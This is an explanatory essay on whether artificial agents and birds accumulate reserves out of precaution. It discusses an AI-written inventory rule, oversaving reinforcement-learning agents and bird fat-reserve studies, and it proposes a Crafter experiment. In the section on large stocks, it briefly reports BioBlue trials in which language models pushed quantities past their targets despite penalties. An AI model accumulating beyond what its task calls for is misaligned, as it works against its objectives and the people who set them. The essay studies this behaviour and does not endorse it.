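In the test on the 34 older problems, Baek asked models to write an ordering rule instead of managing the stock themselves. The strongest model, GPT-5.6 Sol, received a description of a type of problem and a rough range for the numbers in it. It could run code while writing the rule, but had to finish the rule before seeing the test problems.

On the 19 problems in which delivery times were fixed and customers left if the shelf was empty, its rule cost an average of 1.3 per cent less than the best earlier method for each problem, and did about as well or better on 18 of them. On the seven problems with random delivery times, another of its rules cost an average of 0.6 per cent less, and did about as well or better on all of them.

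The strongest rule for fixed delivery times starts from the projected inventory level, the stock the manager expects to have when a new order arrives. GPT-5.6 Sol added a tuned term for its standard deviation, so an order can also depend on how uncertain the projection is, much as the safety stock in the inventory rule depends on the spread of use during a delivery.

The model can therefore turn the logic of precaution into a working rule. But inventory researchers had already published a rule based on the projected level, and Baek describes the model as adapting and tuning familiar ideas. Baek also can't tell how much of the performance depends on the existing literature, because no comparable model has been trained without it. The training data may have included some of the test problems or their solutions, although Baek partly addressed this by testing the rules on new problems.

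Even if GPT-5.6 Sol had invented the rule, this would not show that it tends to keep reserves, because it was designing a policy for someone else's shop and had nothing to lose if the shelves were empty. To find out whether a model tends to stockpile, researchers have to observe what it stores when its instructions don't ask it to manage an inventory and it has other uses for its time.

Unlike language models, the savers in the economic models have not been trained on textbooks, and their networks contain no explicit formula for safety stock. If such an agent keeps more after a bad year, it does so because of its own experience. Their worlds are much simpler than a language model's, but their caution is easier to trace to past shortages.

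Language models can also learn by reinforcement, so a model could in principle acquire such a disposition, but none of these inventory experiments trained a model on shortages. They tested models that had already been trained, whose orders could reflect textbooks, the wording of the prompt or habits from unrelated training.

### Large stocks without precaution

Some agents accumulate more than any risk could justify. *BioBlue*, a small test of language models, ran two older models for 10 trials of 100 steps each. In some trials, the models pushed quantities past their targets even though they lost points for doing so. A margin above a target can be sensible if the quantity may suddenly fall, but not if the excess loses more points than the shortage it might prevent. Ten trials are too few to say how common the problem is. If three out of ten went wrong, for example, the true rate could plausibly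 be between about 7 and 65 per cent.

Kuriksha's savers are a clearer example, because their income is random and precaution is the obvious explanation for their wealth. Some kept saving until they had far more than agents following the best policy ever reach, so Kuriksha had to cap wealth at about twice the most that the optimal agents held.

One cause of the oversaving was an error that reinforced itself. An agent decides how much to save for next year partly by predicting how much it will save next year for the year after. If its rule already makes it save too much, it expects to have little left to spend next year, so it saves even more now. The agents predicted their later saving with an older, slowly changing copy of their rule, which reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it.

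Wealth then made the mistake harder to correct. Marginal utility at a consumption of 100 units is a hundredth of that at 10 units, so a rich agent's errors hardly affect its utility, and it learns very little from them.

The agents most likely to hoard in this way were the children of parents with little wealth. According to Kuriksha, they had learned to manage small savings well but had no experience of large ones, so they made worse decisions once they became rich. Someone who knew only that they had grown up poor and later saved enormous amounts might instead conclude that hardship had taught them caution.

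## An experiment that would separate the explanations

A test of precaution requires a comparison with an agent that knows its future needs. Neither Hafner's Crafter runs nor Kuriksha's simulated savers include one. Biologists have come closer with birds that put on fat or hide seeds, and their experiments contain most of the parts for a test with artificial agents.

### Birds with unpredictable food

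Ekman and Hake (1990) studied the body reserves of greenfinches when foraging success was unpredictable. Pravosudov and Lucas (2000), in *The effect of social dominance on fattening and food-caching behaviour*, list this among several studies in which birds built up larger reserves as starvation became more likely. The greenfinches carried minimal reserves while food was abundant, so they didn't simply get fat whenever they could.

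Pravosudov and Grubb (1997), in *Management of fat reserves and food caches in tufted titmice*, gave captive titmice an unpredictable food supply. The birds significantly increased both their fat at dusk and the food they had hidden. Leaner birds tended to add more fat, while fatter ones tended to hide more food, so measuring only fat or only hidden food would have missed part of the response.

The effect can be large in the wild. Anselme, Otto and Güntürkün (2017), in *How unpredictable access to food increases the body fat of small passerines*, cite a study of blackbirds in which poor foragers, whose access to food was less predictable, put on about 19 g over the winter, while good foragers put on about 9 g. But these blackbirds had competitors nearby, and poor foragers may differ from good ones in other ways besides how predictable their food is.

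In *Great Tit Fat Reserves under Unpredictable Temperatures*, Bednekoff, Biebach and Krebs (1994) varied the birds' energy needs instead of their food. They kept great tits either at a constant 8.5°C or at temperatures that fluctuated between 1.5 and 15.5°C, with the same average. A bird needs more energy on a cold night, and the temperature changed just after the lights went out, too late for the birds to prepare. The birds weighed more in the evening when the temperature was unpredictable. The gatherer faces a very similar problem when she loads her sledge before she knows how long the winter will last. However, the constant temperature removed the variation as well as the uncertainty, so either could explain the difference.

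van Berkel, Bateson and colleagues (2018), in *Can starlings use a reliable cue of future food deprivation*, kept the variation the same. They housed 16 starlings in separate cages and took away their food for five hours on 20 of 42 days. For half the birds, the lights dimmed for 30 minutes before every removal and at no other time. For the rest, the lights dimmed before ten of the removals and on ten ordinary days, so the dimming told them nothing. Birds that understood the warning could have eaten just before each removal and carried less fat the rest of the time.

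The warned birds gained about 0.05 g a day. The others gained about 0.01 g a day more, with a 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference from −0.01 to 0.04. This result is weak evidence against precaution, because the warned birds apparently never learned what the dimming meant. Both groups ate less after it. Some birds fed rapidly just before the researchers took the bowl, so they may have learned to watch for the experimenter instead, in which case both groups had a warning. Starlings can distinguish random from regular sequences in other tasks. Anselme and colleagues describe an experiment in which starlings preferred a variable wait for food more strongly when short and long waits came in random order than when they alternated.

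Pravosudov and Lucas tested the effect of company by keeping each of 28 Carolina chickadees alone in an aviary for ten days and with one other bird for another ten. The birds in the six pairs with unlimited food gained more weight during the day when they had company (P = 0.007), but neither their morning nor their evening weight differed significantly from when they were alone. They also lost more weight at night when they had company, perhaps because social contact raised their metabolism, so the larger daytime gain isn't clear evidence of a larger reserve.

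The other eight pairs could eat for only four 15-minute periods a day, at partly random times. All of them regularly hid seeds, and company had no significant effect on how many they hid or how much they weighed. The experiment had a good chance of detecting a half-gram change in weight but very little chance of detecting a modest change in hiding. With unlimited food, only two birds hid any seeds while the researchers were watching.

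The chickadees stored food even with no competitor in their enclosure, but their food was scarce as well as unpredictable, and they had grown up in the wild among other birds. An artificial agent can learn in a world that has never contained a rival.

### A building game

Crafter would be a good starting point. Hafner wrote it in Python so that others could extend it. Researchers can read an agent's exact inventory, although the agent sees only an image. The proposed modified version could work as follows.

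The agent lives beside a forest and a building site. Every 200 steps it receives an order for between 0 and 10 logs, with each number equally likely, and has 20 steps to fill it. At delivery, it loses 9 points for each missing log and 1 point for each log left over. The leftovers then rot, so the agent starts again with none. An episode of 10,000 steps contains 50 orders. To keep the problem simple, the designers would switch off hunger and monsters.

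The agent always sees a number beside its inventory. When orders are known in advance, this is the size of the next order. When orders are random, the number is drawn separately from the same range, so it doesn't help the agent predict the next order. Orders have the same mean and spread in both conditions, just as both groups of starlings lost their food equally often.

Logs float down a river from the forest to the site. With a short replacement delay they take five steps, so the agent can wait for the order before cutting. With a long delay they take 100 steps, so only logs cut before the order will arrive in time. The experiment varies the floating time rather than the distance to the forest because a long walk would give the agent a reason to fetch many logs at once even if it knew exactly what it needed.

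The rival is a second learning agent with its own orders to fill. It can enter the forest as each order arrives, and sometimes it cuts every tree before the first agent can reach one. The trees grow back in time for the next order. In another condition, a storm replaces the rival and destroys the trees at the moments when a rival emptied the forest in earlier games. The agent then loses its supply just as often, but from a cause its actions can't affect.

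Just before each delivery, the researchers would count all the agent's logs, including any in storage, and subtract the size of the order. The agent's surplus is the average of this difference over many orders. The researchers should count the logs the agent holds rather than the logs it has cut, because a stock can grow without more gathering. Similarly, Bateson, Andrews and colleagues, in *Food insecurity increases energetic efficiency, not food consumption*, found that starlings in small groups gained weight during one to two weeks of insecure food without eating more.

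### What each explanation predicts

The costs and orders are the same as in the earlier inventory example, where the best stock was nine. An agent that holds nine logs for every order has an average surplus of four, because the average order is for five. It needs to do this only if it doesn't know the order and can't get more logs in time.

Suppose the rival or the storm empties the forest on one order in five. With known orders, the agent can cut exactly what it needs beforehand, so its surplus is still 0. With random orders and a short delay, it should cut seven logs in advance. The seventh has a 4 in 11 chance of being needed, and if it is needed, there is a 1 in 5 chance that the forest is empty and the log saves 9 points. Cutting it therefore saves about 0.65 points on average, slightly more than the expected loss of 0.64 points from having it left over. An eighth log isn't worthwhile.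 The agent can cut more if the forest is still standing, so its surplus averages about 2.4.

With random orders and a long delay, an empty forest makes no difference, because newly cut logs would arrive too late anyway.

The table gives the predicted surplus for all 12 conditions. The length of the delay doesn't affect the predictions for known orders. A zero means no surplus on average, and an agent that prepares badly could fall below zero.

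| Orders and delay | What may empty the forest | Unknown needs | Rivals | Known needs and rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known, short or long | Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Known, short or long | Storm | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Known, short or long | Rival | 0 | Above 0 | 0 |
| Random, short | Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Random, short | Storm | 2.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Random, short | Rival | 2.4 | Above 0 | 0 |
| Random, long | Nothing | 4 | 0 | 0 |
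| Random, long | Storm | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Random, long | Rival | 4 | Above 0 | 0 |

The column for rivals gives the strict version of that position, that agents accumulate only because of other agents. Someone who accepts that a storm can have the same effect as a neighbour emptying the forest would predict a surplus in both cases, but a larger one with the rival.

A rival may also make an agent cut the same number of logs earlier. This wouldn't change the surplus, so the researchers should record when the agent cuts each log.

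### Costs, caps and rewards

If there were no penalty for carrying extra logs, a surplus would do little to distinguish precaution from habit. Neither an agent preparing for the largest possible order nor one that picked up logs out of habit would have a reason to avoid holding 20 logs or 50. Penalizing leftover logs gives the precautionary agent a reason to stop at nine.

The researchers could also raise the holding cost from 1 to 9. The best stock would then fall to five, and the precautionary surplus should disappear even though the orders are as unpredictable as before. This would help rule out another effect of uncertainty. Anselme and colleagues propose that unpredictable food makes birds search harder, through a motivational state they call incentive hope. They see this as one way birds may come to insure themselves against starvation, so the two explanations are compatible for birds.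 But an artificial agent could search harder under uncertainty without preparing for anything, for instance because its training rewards curiosity. Its surplus might then persist even when the higher holding cost made it wasteful.

Researchers would have to raise Crafter's limit of nine logs, perhaps to 50. Otherwise, they couldn't tell an agent that had stopped at the best stock from one that had run out of room. They would also have to prevent the agent from getting rid of logs just before the count. None of Crafter's 17 actions drops an item, but placing a table uses up wood, so they should remove that action.

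Logs must earn no reward, because Crafter's usual point for collecting wood would give the agent a reason to gather it even with no orders to fill. In the building game, the agent loses points for missing and leftover logs at the same moment, so discounting reduces both penalties by the same proportion and doesn't change the best number of logs to stock.

### Training apart, then changing places

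The researchers should train separate agents from scratch in each condition, so that a lone agent can't have learned its habits from rivals. Hafner repeated the training ten times for each method, and every run of a million steps took less than a day on one graphics processor. At that speed, ten runs in each of the 12 conditions would take less than 120 processor-days, plus the time to train the rivals. The agents would each place about 5,000 orders in a million steps, though they might need more to learn the game well.

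Before comparing the surpluses, the researchers should check that agents with known orders use the number on the screen, stocking more when it is higher and less when it is lower. If they don't, they are like the starlings that never learned what the dimmed lights meant, and a similar surplus in the known and random conditions would not be evidence for or against precaution.

The researchers could then move trained agents between conditions. An agent trained with a rival might keep holding extra logs when alone, much as an agent that imitates people may copy habits from shared servers. If an agent trained alone began to hold more as soon as a rival appeared, before any further training, it would be responding to something it could already recognise, such as a thinner forest.

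An agent trained with random orders had good reason to ignore the number on the screen, so it can be expected to keep its surplus at first when it moves to the known condition. The researchers would have to continue its training and see whether the surplus disappears as the agent learns that the number is now reliable.

The same comparison would work with people and money. An experimenter could pay volunteers an income that varied from round to round, show half of them every future payment and the other half only the odds, and compare their savings. Volunteers wouldn't need long training. But they would bring habits from a lifetime among employers, lenders and competitors, so an agent trained from scratch would give better evidence of what an agent can learn alone.

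### What the results would rule out

The clearest evidence for precaution would be a lone agent that keeps about four surplus logs when orders are random and the delay is long, but almost none when orders are known or the delay is short. No rival could have caused that surplus, and neither a known order nor a reward for holding logs would explain it. The result would rule out the strict versions of both other positions, at least for this kind of agent.

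If agents held a surplus only when they had a rival, and not when a storm emptied the forest equally often, the precautionary explanation would be wrong for them. The inventory rule would still describe their best choice, but uncertainty alone wouldn't have been enough to make them learn it.

A surplus would be especially informative when the agent knows its orders and has a rival, because the agent could have met its own needs without the extra logs. In the basic game, the agent's reward doesn't depend on how well the rival does. The researchers could add a version in which it does, to find out whether agents take logs just to keep them from the rival.

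If the surpluses are equal with the rival and with the storm, that would suggest the rival matters only as a risk to supply. But the storm copies how often the rival emptied the forest, and that frequency may have risen because each agent was trying to cut before the other. The researchers should therefore report how often the forest was empty throughout training. If it was empty more often as training went on, competition could still have caused the larger stocks, even though a storm on the same schedule produced them too.

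If agents held the same surplus whether orders were known or random, and had clearly learned to read the number, uncertainty about orders couldn't explain the surplus. Habit or a learning error would be more likely, especially if the surplus stayed the same when the holding cost rose.

Finally, the agents might hold no surplus in any condition. This would fit the view that agents gather only for known needs and rewards, but it could also mean that they had learned the game badly, since holding nine logs works much better than holding five when orders are random and the delay is long. To tell which, the researchers could start some agents with the nine-log policy and see whether they keep it after further training.
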